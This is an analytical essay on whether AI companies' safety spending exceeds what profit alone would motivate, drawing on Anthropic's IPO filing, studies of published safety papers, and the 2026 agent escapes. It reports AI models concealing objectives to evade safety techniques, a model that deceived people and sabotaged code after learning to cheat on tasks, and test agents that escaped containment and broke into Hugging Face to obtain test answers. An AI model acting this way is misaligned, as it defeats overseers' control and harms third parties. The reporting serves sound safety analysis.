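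### What Anthropic's leaders have claimed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that the founders had no idea at first how they would make money. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that they soon found what Amodei calls "synergies" between their safety work and what businesses wanted. Companies worry about hallucinations and prompt injection, and they want to know why a model gives the answers it does, a question Anthropic's interpretability researchers also study. Amodei adds that selling to businesses keeps a developer's incentives healthier, because a company that depends on consumers' attention has a reason to make its products addictive. The lawsuits over ChatGPT's flattery give this some support. But business customers can also want things that hurt other people, such as a shop that wants its chatbot to lie about a discount.

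According to Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, customers who say they trust Claude mean that it rarely hallucinates and does what they ask. If she is right, the safety that helps sell Claude is mostly reliability, which a developer interested only in profit would also supply.

Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, made a broader claim to WIRED in December 2025. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" That is true, but a customer can prefer a safe model without being willing to pay for the part of its safety that protects strangers. Similarly, nobody asks for dirtier electricity, but plenty of people buy the cheapest electricity available.

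Dario Amodei also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic is "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and makes it harder for itself with "all this safety stuff", which he thinks it does more of than others (Fortune (2026)). This is consistent with the talk of synergies as long as he means different safety work, because Anthropic can't claim that the same project is both good business and a sacrifice.

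The company's most ambitious argument is that it can change how its rivals behave. In Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei argues that the company can start a "race to the top" on safety by how it competes. If a developer wins customers by being careful, others will have to match it, and safety will improve even at companies that care only about sales.

This creates a difficulty for the counterfactual criterion. The lab in the earlier example spends 12 units on safety when profit alone would justify 9. Suppose its models win so many customers that four rivals, each spending 9, raise their spending to 12 to keep up. Together the rivals have added 12 units that would not exist without the first lab. But profit now requires every developer to spend 12, so anyone who measures the first lab against the new baseline gives it no credit. A fair assessment has to compare the market with what it would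 have been if the first lab had never entered it, which is much harder to estimate than a rival's current spending.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But competition for customers spreads only the practices that customers notice and value. A rival that loses the bank's business over invented fees will work on that problem, and it can win the bank back without studying deception.

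### Why businesses buy Claude

Some direct evidence suggests that buyers care about safety. Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than competing models. Kahn adds that independent safety tests support their view.

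Market shares and sales figures are less informative, because they show that businesses like Claude but not why. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic about a third of the business market in 2025, against 25 per cent for OpenAI and about 20 per cent for Google. OpenAI disputes the figures. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports to investors put Anthropic slightly ahead in sales to businesses that build the companies' models into their products, at $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

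Most of the customers in Kahn's article had other reasons for choosing Claude. Figma, a design software company, chose it for a new product because it wrote consistently impressive code. IBM liked how it handled old programming languages such as COBOL, which banks still depend on. Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes, and Microsoft found it better with spreadsheets and presentations. Of the five companies whose reasons Kahn gives, only Salesforce mentions security, and it was reporting its customers' opinion. Five companies picked by a journalist may not be representative, but Kahn also concludes that Claude has been winning businesses largely by doing their tasks better than its rivals.

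The timing of Anthropic's growth supports the same conclusion. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, attributes the company's success to software engineers, who adopted Claude early, and to Claude Code, its programming tool, which became popular at the end of 2025. Revenue grew by 48 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, 132 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 144 per cent in the second. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, so its reputation for caution was years old by then, whereas Claude's programming ability had changed. The data retention rule, the safety measure that businesses noticed most, seems if anything to have contributed to the slowdown that followed.

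Customers' stated reasons may nevertheless understate how much safety matters. Suppose a bank considers five models. Its security staff reject two as too easy to manipulate, and its engineers then choose Claude because it writes the best code of the remaining three. The engineers will say they bought Claude for its code, even though the security check removed two competitors, one of which might have written better code for less money. But once most leading models pass the check, a developer gains nothing more from exceeding its standard.

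A better test would compare models that are about equally good at programming but differ in safety, and the market may eventually make that comparison possible. Kahn found that rivals' models were considerably cheaper than Claude, and that most businesses would pay extra for even a slight advantage in accuracy. If competitors caught up on accuracy and Claude still cost more, the price difference would roughly measure what buyers pay for trust, though some of it would reflect habit and the trouble of switching.

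### What the filing counts as a cost

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh profit against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz points out that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

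*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026) suggested in June that this structure might lower the price investors would pay. At a valuation of $1 trillion, each percentage point of discount would equal $10 billion. But the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, before falling closer to $1 trillion, so the structure evidently did not deter investors.

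Anthropic's public benefit charter may not have frightened investors because it commits the company to so little. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter to explain the purpose of such a charter. Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders obliged them to accept it, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company. A public benefit charter is meant to free directors from that obligation. It makes giving up profit easier, but a board that never wanted to do so could probably still describe its decisions as balanced.

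About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

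Other risks arise from the company's own commitments. Anthropic warns that opponents may quote its public statements about the dangers of AI against it in court. A November amendment added that the company might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that require stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Rijo explains that reaching it could trigger extra safety rules.

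These warnings are weak evidence that the commitments are expensive. Investors can sue if a company fails to mention a serious risk, so lawyers tend to mention everything. The list of risks to shareholders is more useful as a list of the reasons a profit-seeking company would have for doing safety work. Such a company would be unlikely to spend money preventing harms that aren't on it.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, looked for harms that the prospectus leaves out. He keeps a register of 103 risks from AI that records who was harmed, including people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor who lost skills after relying too much on an algorithm. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of skills. Chakravorti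 wants the company to publish a second document on how its products could harm everyone else. Some of those harms may later affect shareholders through lawsuits or new laws, and would then become part of the baseline.

### The Pentagon dispute

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's promises comes when public benefit conflicts with profit. The company had already faced one such conflict. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year, $200 million contract. By February 2026 the government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because this could include mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk under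 two laws.

Anthropic sued. In August a federal district court ruled largely in its favor, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, consider other suppliers or demand extra protection in their contracts.

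A choice that loses money is better evidence of a motive beyond profit than statements about safety are, because a company interested only in profit would make the statements but would usually avoid the loss. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to care only about profit or to care about something else as well. If developers with the wider motive would refuse a request like the Pentagon's 60 per cent of the time, and purely commercial ones 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability that this developer has the wider motive from 50 per cent to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent.

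The refusal is weaker evidence if it also brings commercial benefits. Suppose it impresses customers and staff enough that a purely commercial developer would refuse 40 per cent of the time. The chance of a wider motive is then only 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 60 per cent. The benefits wouldn't need to be large to match the value of the contract, which was about $100 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of the rate at which Anthropic was earning revenue at the end of 2025. Kahn reports that the company's mission has helped it keep researchers while Meta was reportedly offering some in the field hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. If its reputation lets it pay each of them $20,000 a year less than they could get elsewhere, the total saving would match the value of the contract.

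But the contract was only a small part of what Anthropic risked. The company lost the entire federal government as a customer, and private buyers may also hesitate to use a supplier that the government calls a security risk. Anthropic may not have expected so harsh a response when it first refused, in which case the refusal was a smaller sacrifice than it looks now. Its later conduct is stronger evidence that it would accept such losses, because it kept fighting for months after the consequences were clear. A company that had merely misjudged the Pentagon would probably have tried to settle.

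The cost of the refusal would not show up as spending on safety, and neither would the subscriptions a developer loses by making its chatbot franker. The refusal mostly protects outsiders, such as people the government might have watched.

Anthropic's gifts are easier to quantify. Its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It has also promised at least 5 per cent of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and its founders have committed to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. This is good evidence that they want more than profit. But donations are not safety work, and founders who plan to give away most of their wealth still have a strong reason to increase it.

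### How critics read the pitch

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

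Some of this is to be expected in a document written for investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $59 billion at the midpoint. A company asking for that much money has a reason to play down its willingness to give up profit. The day before, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the same critic had credited Anthropic with doing good things "at substantial cost". If both judgements are right, the company has behaved better than its prospectus suggests, and the worry is that new shareholders will hold it to the prospectus.

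In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson (2026), who writes about technology business, argues that Anthropic's sincere belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. If Anthropic is the developer most likely to handle powerful AI well, almost anything that helps it win, including releasing a stronger model, can count as a contribution to safety. Thompson also sympathises with cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release, and two months later it sold the public a version with safeguards.

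Thompson's point separates why Anthropic does safety work from whether that work would have happened anyway. The Pentagon dispute suggests that Anthropic has motives beyond profit. But if those motives mostly lead it to do what an ambitious competitor would do anyway, they produce little additional safety work. The refusal is a clear exception, as was the effort to keep monitoring for misuse when dropping it would have been cheaper.

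People who worry about human extinction have been harsher. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares addresses the argument that AI developers cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is unsure whether this could justify building such a dangerous technology, but insists that anyone who accepts the argument has an even greater duty to try to change the conditions that make the race seem necessary. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

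In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who replied that the company has sought to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, "and to make safety something on which AI companies compete". The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

In its reply, Anthropic compares itself with its rivals, which is also the comparison used in the counterfactual criterion. Soares and Adler criticize the company for falling short of what they think the danger requires.

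## What company research leaves out: two studies of published papers

A donor who applies the counterfactual criterion has to predict which research companies will pay for. Published papers are a better guide than a prospectus, which gives few details, because they show what a company's researchers have been working on. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted such papers by topic and asked which topics companies had little business reason to take up. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

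### Eighty papers and three incentives

Delaney and colleagues collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had posted on their websites, or whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept only technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help people do large-scale harm, which left 80 papers. They put each paper in the category it fitted best.

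| Area of research | Papers | Share | Forecast for the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving training on human feedback | 31 | 39% | continued work |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | continued work |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | continued work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | continued work |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 4% | some increase |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | some increase |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | 3% | continued neglect |
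| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | some increase |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% | continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | continued neglect |
| Control (containing models that may be misaligned) | 0 | 0% | some increase |

Delaney and colleagues based their forecasts on whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. A developer interested only in profit would respond to the same three incentives, so the forecasts are in effect estimates of what safety work such a developer would fund in each area.

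Companies have all three incentives to work on robustness. A robust system keeps working acceptably when given unfamiliar inputs or deliberately attacked. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. A more robust system would not have done this. Regulators are likely to demand proof of reliability for driverless cars and surgical robots, and companies can sell a robust system for riskier tasks. Its greater caution may make its best performance slightly worse, but Delaney and colleagues thought this would often be worthwhile. They also suspected that companies did more work on robustness than they published, since a paper on a defence can help attackers get round it.

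The honesty category had only three papers, but Delaney and colleagues expected more because customers want models they can rely on. Regulation was a weaker incentive. China's draft rules of 2023 required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version dropped this, probably because no model could comply. The category also combines work that customers would pay for, such as reducing false answers, with attempts to find out what a model knows but does not say. Delaney and colleagues thought these attempts were too theoretical to attract most companies, so the number of honesty papers could grow while the work that most needs a donor stayed neglected.

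The largest category has the same problem. Much research on human feedback benefits companies quickly because it refines the kind of training that produced InstructGPT. But the category also includes debate, in which two AI systems argue a question before a human judge, to help people supervise models that know more than they do. Debate was years from practical use, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that were ready. A donor who ruled out the whole category because it contained 31 papers would have overlooked debate.

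All three incentives discourage companies from research on model organisms. Just as biologists study mice when they cannot experiment on people, AI researchers can train a fairly simple model to be deceptive and then test whether safety techniques correct it. Newspapers might report only that the company had built a deceptive AI. The results could encourage governments to regulate, and a court might more readily find a company negligent if its own research had revealed a danger. The company also learns little from simple models about how to improve its best products. On this reasoning, a developer that cared only about profit would decline to fund the research and might prefer that nobody did it.

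Multi-agent safety has the problem Critch described, that blame is hard to assign when several companies' systems cause harm together. Safety by design was too far off to help sales. But the British government had committed £59 million to one version of it, and a donor would have to take that into account too.

### What the count could miss

Each of the 80 papers accounts for 1.25 percentage points, so three more papers on model organisms would have put that area ahead of honesty. Delaney and colleagues searched for papers partly by words in their titles. That search missed some of DeepMind's research on cooperation between AI systems, including a set of tests called Melting Pot, so the zero for multi-agent safety is too low.

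Unpublished work is a bigger problem because companies have the most reason to keep research secret when it would improve a competitor's products or help an attacker, and they are likely to fund such research for commercial reasons. The commercial share of a company's safety research is therefore probably larger than the share among its published papers.

The forecasts also leave out the values of founders and staff, although all three companies began partly as attempts to reduce the risks of AI. Delaney and colleagues could not tell how these values would affect which research areas the companies chose, and thought growing profits might weaken the values. The method is therefore a good guide to what a purely commercial company would do, but less reliable for Anthropic.

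A donor may have reason to fund work that companies are already doing, such as safety evaluations, because tests by someone with no stake in the result might not otherwise exist. A company has an incentive to write tests that its own models will pass, and an outside evaluator that depends on the company's fees has an incentive to be lenient. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists might usefully support evaluations however much companies spent on them.

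### Harms from products already on sale

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that companies also publish too little about the harm their products do once people are using them.

Their sample is much larger, with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which they classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from Meta, Microsoft, six American universities and the three companies in the earlier study. They used a language model to help sort the safety papers into eight categories. They split credit for shared papers according to each institution's share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the titles and abstracts for words associated with risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and with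 harms such as misinformation.

Company safety research focused on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. About 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI, or 4 per cent, touched on any of the high-risk subjects. Six dealt with how models influence people's behaviour, a category that included persuasion and sycophancy. None dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. The sample ends a month before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

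The paper counts by subject fit the idea that companies study the harms their customers complain about. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, and the universities published 28, although they published more than twice as many papers overall. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer, while the universities published 53.

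But commercial interest cannot explain the whole gap, because the universities, which had no products to protect, also devoted only 6 per cent of their papers to the high-risk subjects. Another reason, according to Strauss and colleagues, is that outsiders cannot see the records of how people use commercial models. The search was also crude. For example, it looked for medical research with terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that used none of them.

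The two studies find the gap in different places mainly because they define safety differently. Delaney and colleagues counted only research relevant to large-scale accidents and misuse, so they would have excluded a paper on bad financial advice. Strauss and colleagues covered research on the whole life of a product but sorted it into broad categories. They would probably have put a paper on deliberately deceptive models under alignment or testing, so a shortage of such papers would not show in their totals.

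They also disagree about the cause. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws researchers towards speculative dangers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect some of the most speculative work because it isn't profitable. Both could be partly right. Companies publish a lot on making models behave well and testing them before release, which also helps to sell the models. They publish less on what happens to users after release and on dangers that no current product poses.

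However, a lack of papers on harms to users does not necessarily mean a lack of work. A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may fix it without telling anyone. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies monitor their products closely, but point out that the records could be used against them in court. Companies may therefore fix such problems without outside funding but not publish the evidence. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers access to the records and protecting companies that share them from some legal liability. This might achieve more than a grant, because money alone would not give a university researcher access to a company's logs.

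### How the 2024 forecast has held up

Delaney and colleagues had written that Anthropic might keep working on model organisms even against its commercial interests, because its researchers had pioneered the method. Anthropic did continue, and in March 2025 it published an experiment in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Four other teams tried to discover the objective without being told what it was, and three succeeded. OpenAI published research that year on how training a model to give bad answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely.

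Fear of bad publicity also proved weaker than assumed in the forecast. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models for misalignment. The tests used finished models rather than model organisms, but the results were just as likely to produce embarrassing headlines. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that such tests were becoming "a significant focus" for its alignment researchers.

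The forecast for model organisms was therefore wrong in that leading companies did not abandon the area, though only a recount by the same method could show how far its share has risen above 1 per cent. Conviction is the best explanation for Anthropic's early work, since the legal and reputational risks remained. But the research has also become more useful commercially. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to deceive people and sabotage code. Customers would pay to avoid the cheating, so a developer now has a business reason to find out what causes it and what other behaviour accompanies it.

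The incentives have changed more clearly in multi-agent safety. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, swarms of agents built by leading companies broke out of containment in the summer of 2026 and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge. Delaney and colleagues had expected blame to be hard to assign because they were thinking of systems from different developers. When all the agents in a swarm belong to one company, that company is clearly to blame and has an obvious reason to study how its agents behave together.

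Their reasoning still applies to agents from different companies. Suppose two banks let agents from different developers set their overdraft fees, and the agents learn that both banks earn more if neither undercuts the other. The banks will not complain because they profit, and their customers pay more and may never find out why. Delaney and colleagues cite signs that much simpler pricing algorithms have already colluded over fuel prices. Research on preventing this would protect people who neither buy nor sell the agents, so it is still a good candidate for donor funding. The incentives for safety by design have not changed comparably, because companies still make their money from the training methods it would replace.

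### Interpretability becomes a product

Delaney and colleagues had more trouble explaining why companies published so much on interpretability. Customers would seldom notice progress, and the benefits to products were indirect. Companies might even worry that better interpretability tools would hasten laws requiring them to explain their models' decisions. Anthropic had written most of the papers, so Delaney and colleagues suggested that the high count might reflect that company's values and history more than any general incentive.

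Investors have since put a lot of money into companies that sell interpretability. The best-known start-up, Goodfire, raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform for finding the causes of unwanted behaviour inside a model, so that developers can correct them in training or watch for them in use. The company says it has halved hallucinations in one language model. It has also studied a medical model to find a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. Its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic.

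Developers can also use Goodfire's tools to find which training data to change. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data, described how Goodfire traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the model's wider gains in ability. A developer with no interest in safety would pay for this, because it removes a fault with little harm to the rest of the product.

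OpenAI's interest seems to have come from security breaches instead. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and other leaders had spoken repeatedly with Goodfire that summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused the breaches. They considered a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Understanding why agents break out is much closer to the deception study than to the bank's fix, and a commercial buyer considered paying billions for it, apparently because it feared another breach.

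Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata argues that the insides of models may be less tangled than they look. Researchers had found a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats, and took it as a sign of hopeless complexity. Cammarata found that it responded to a V shape that cars and cats share. Among the critics of his argument, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

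Goodfire's investors are paying for some basic research along with the product, such as work on how an old image model recognises cats, which no customer needs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved the other way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explain that the team has turned from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems on which it can measure progress. They give safety reasons for the change, so a preference for quick, measurable results does not have to come from customers.

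The incentives in interpretability changed after the companies had done much of the early work. In 2022 a donor could reasonably have thought that the field needed money, but a donor in late 2026 should probably leave debugging tools to investors and look for interpretability research that has no buyer, such as checking start-ups' claims about their own methods.

### Whether safety start-ups can reduce severe risks

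Eric Ho, now Goodfire's chief executive, predicted this route in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, before the company became successful. He argued that many start-ups would have to begin with short-term safety problems, but that this would put them in a position to tackle long-term risks later. Goodfire's progress fits the first half of the prediction, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how often the second half will come true.

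Mawby and Landes argue for these companies in *AI safety needs startups*. Both have worked on an incubator run by BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, and Mawby is building a safety company, so they are not neutral. They accept that markets are terrible at pricing safety. But they argue that a product reaches more people than a research paper, and that sales show whether anyone finds it useful, while a non-profit can spend years on the wrong problem as long as its funders are happy. The version on BlueDot's site suggests products such as interpretability tools, systems for running evaluations and monitors that detect misuse.

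Mawby and Landes also challenge the assumption that somebody will do profitable safety work anyway. Online payments had existed since the 1990s, but nobody made them easy for programmers until Stripe's founders did in 2010. A founder who brings a safety product to market only six months sooner than someone else would have may still do a lot of good if AI is advancing quickly.

Suppose a start-up launches a monitoring tool that prevents $40 million of harm a year. Without the start-up, there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival would have launched the same tool six months later, and a 30 per cent chance that nobody would have for five years. The start-up therefore brings the tool forward by an average of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.85 years, which prevents $74 million of harm. Most of that, $60 million, comes from the chance that nobody else would have acted for five years. A donor who assumed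 that the market fills every profitable gap immediately would give the start-up no credit.

That chance is probably small for the most ordinary products. In the comments on *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a reader observed that much of the AI work at an ordinary employer already consisted of the tasks the post recommended. The reply conceded that reliability and security get healthy priority in commercial AI. The Stripe argument is stronger for a tool that few people have thought of than for another hallucination checker.

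A start-up may also drift towards whatever sells. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, an April 2026 post, argues that lawsuits, fines and nervous investors do more for safety than altruism, and that AI safety could become an industry as cybersecurity did. But it also quotes critics. Kat Woods thinks for-profits distort their founders' incentives massively and non-profits only slightly, because customers want to improve their own lives rather than the world: "Going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that founders can easily justify each compromise until they can no longer change course.

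The drift could even make matters worse. A commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* thinks almost all start-ups are good for the world, but that people who expect very powerful AI are unusually likely to notice that building it is the way to make a profit. Mawby and Landes call Anthropic the strongest example of a safety company that now speeds up AI development. One of their readers objects that unreliability limits dangerous uses of AI such as mass surveillance, so fixing its mistakes would remove some protection. They reply that companies are racing for money and national security, and would be unlikely to slow down just because their models still made errors.

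Work on severe risks has some customers, mostly the developers themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups tested GPT-5 for scheming and deception. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks investigating how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

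Goodfire is now assessing a company that recently considered buying it for billions of dollars. Its investors would gain if that interest revived, so they have a reason to want a favorable report. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Goodfire may well assess the company honestly. But conflicts of this kind led Delaney and colleagues to recommend public or charitable money for evaluations. A non-profit assessor also needs the developer's permission for access, but it has no shareholders hoping to sell to the developer.

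Start-ups are better placed when the danger would hurt the buyer. A monitor sold to banks to keep agents within their instructions might also catch an agent trying to escape its developer's control. A monitor that looked only for biological weapons would be harder to sell. Mawby and Landes answer that once companies can buy a safety product, governments can require them to use it. A start-up that built such a monitor with a donor's help might sell very few at first, but it would make possible a law requiring every bank to have one.

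## After the Hugging Face break-in: a baseline that moves

The best-known escape of the summer of 2026 ended at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems and had lowered their usual safeguards for the test, as it later explained (OpenAI, 2026). Agents running on the models got out of the testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets.

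Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of any test, and OpenAI said that its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The harm was an externality, so before July a developer that thought only about sales had little reason to spend much on containing models it was still testing. The break-in gave it several reasons, and the baseline of safety work that developers would fund for profit alone probably rose as a result.

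### What the break-in cost OpenAI

Few signs point to customers leaving. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes an executive at Presidio, a business technology supplier, who called the loss of control "extremely scary". PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) advised banks to take notice because the episode had revived the debate over using closed or open models. But a bank could not escape the problem by switching to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which soon found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

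Businesses were also moving away from OpenAI before the break-in, so it would be hard to blame the incident for any later losses. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that in April, 34.4 per cent of businesses using Ramp, an expense management company, had adopted Anthropic's products and 32.3 per cent had adopted OpenAI's.

The direct costs were small for a company of OpenAI's size. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of the investigation at between $4 million and $15 million. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. A bad reaction from investors could cost far more. The Week (2026) suggested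 that the incident might hurt OpenAI's share sale, planned for 2027. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a fall of 0.1 per cent would cost shareholders $1 billion, ten times what Hugging Face asked for.

State governments posed the most direct threat. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, and the state demanded that OpenAI stop testing until it could show its tests were under control. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reported that a coalition of 15 states had demanded an explanation.

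California sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. Four days before California sued, advocacy groups had sued five leading AI companies to halt the development of new models (LAist, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), so OpenAI's rivals also have some reason to worry.

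California is also seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, for every violation of a law against unfair competition. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. If a court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one by each defendant for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. A company deciding how much to spend on avoiding a similar suit has to guess which figure is closer.

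California argues in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. In economic terms, the state is demanding that OpenAI bear the cost of its externality. If the state wins, keeping models contained during tests will be commercially motivated safety work at every developer that does business in California.

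### Pauses and new rules

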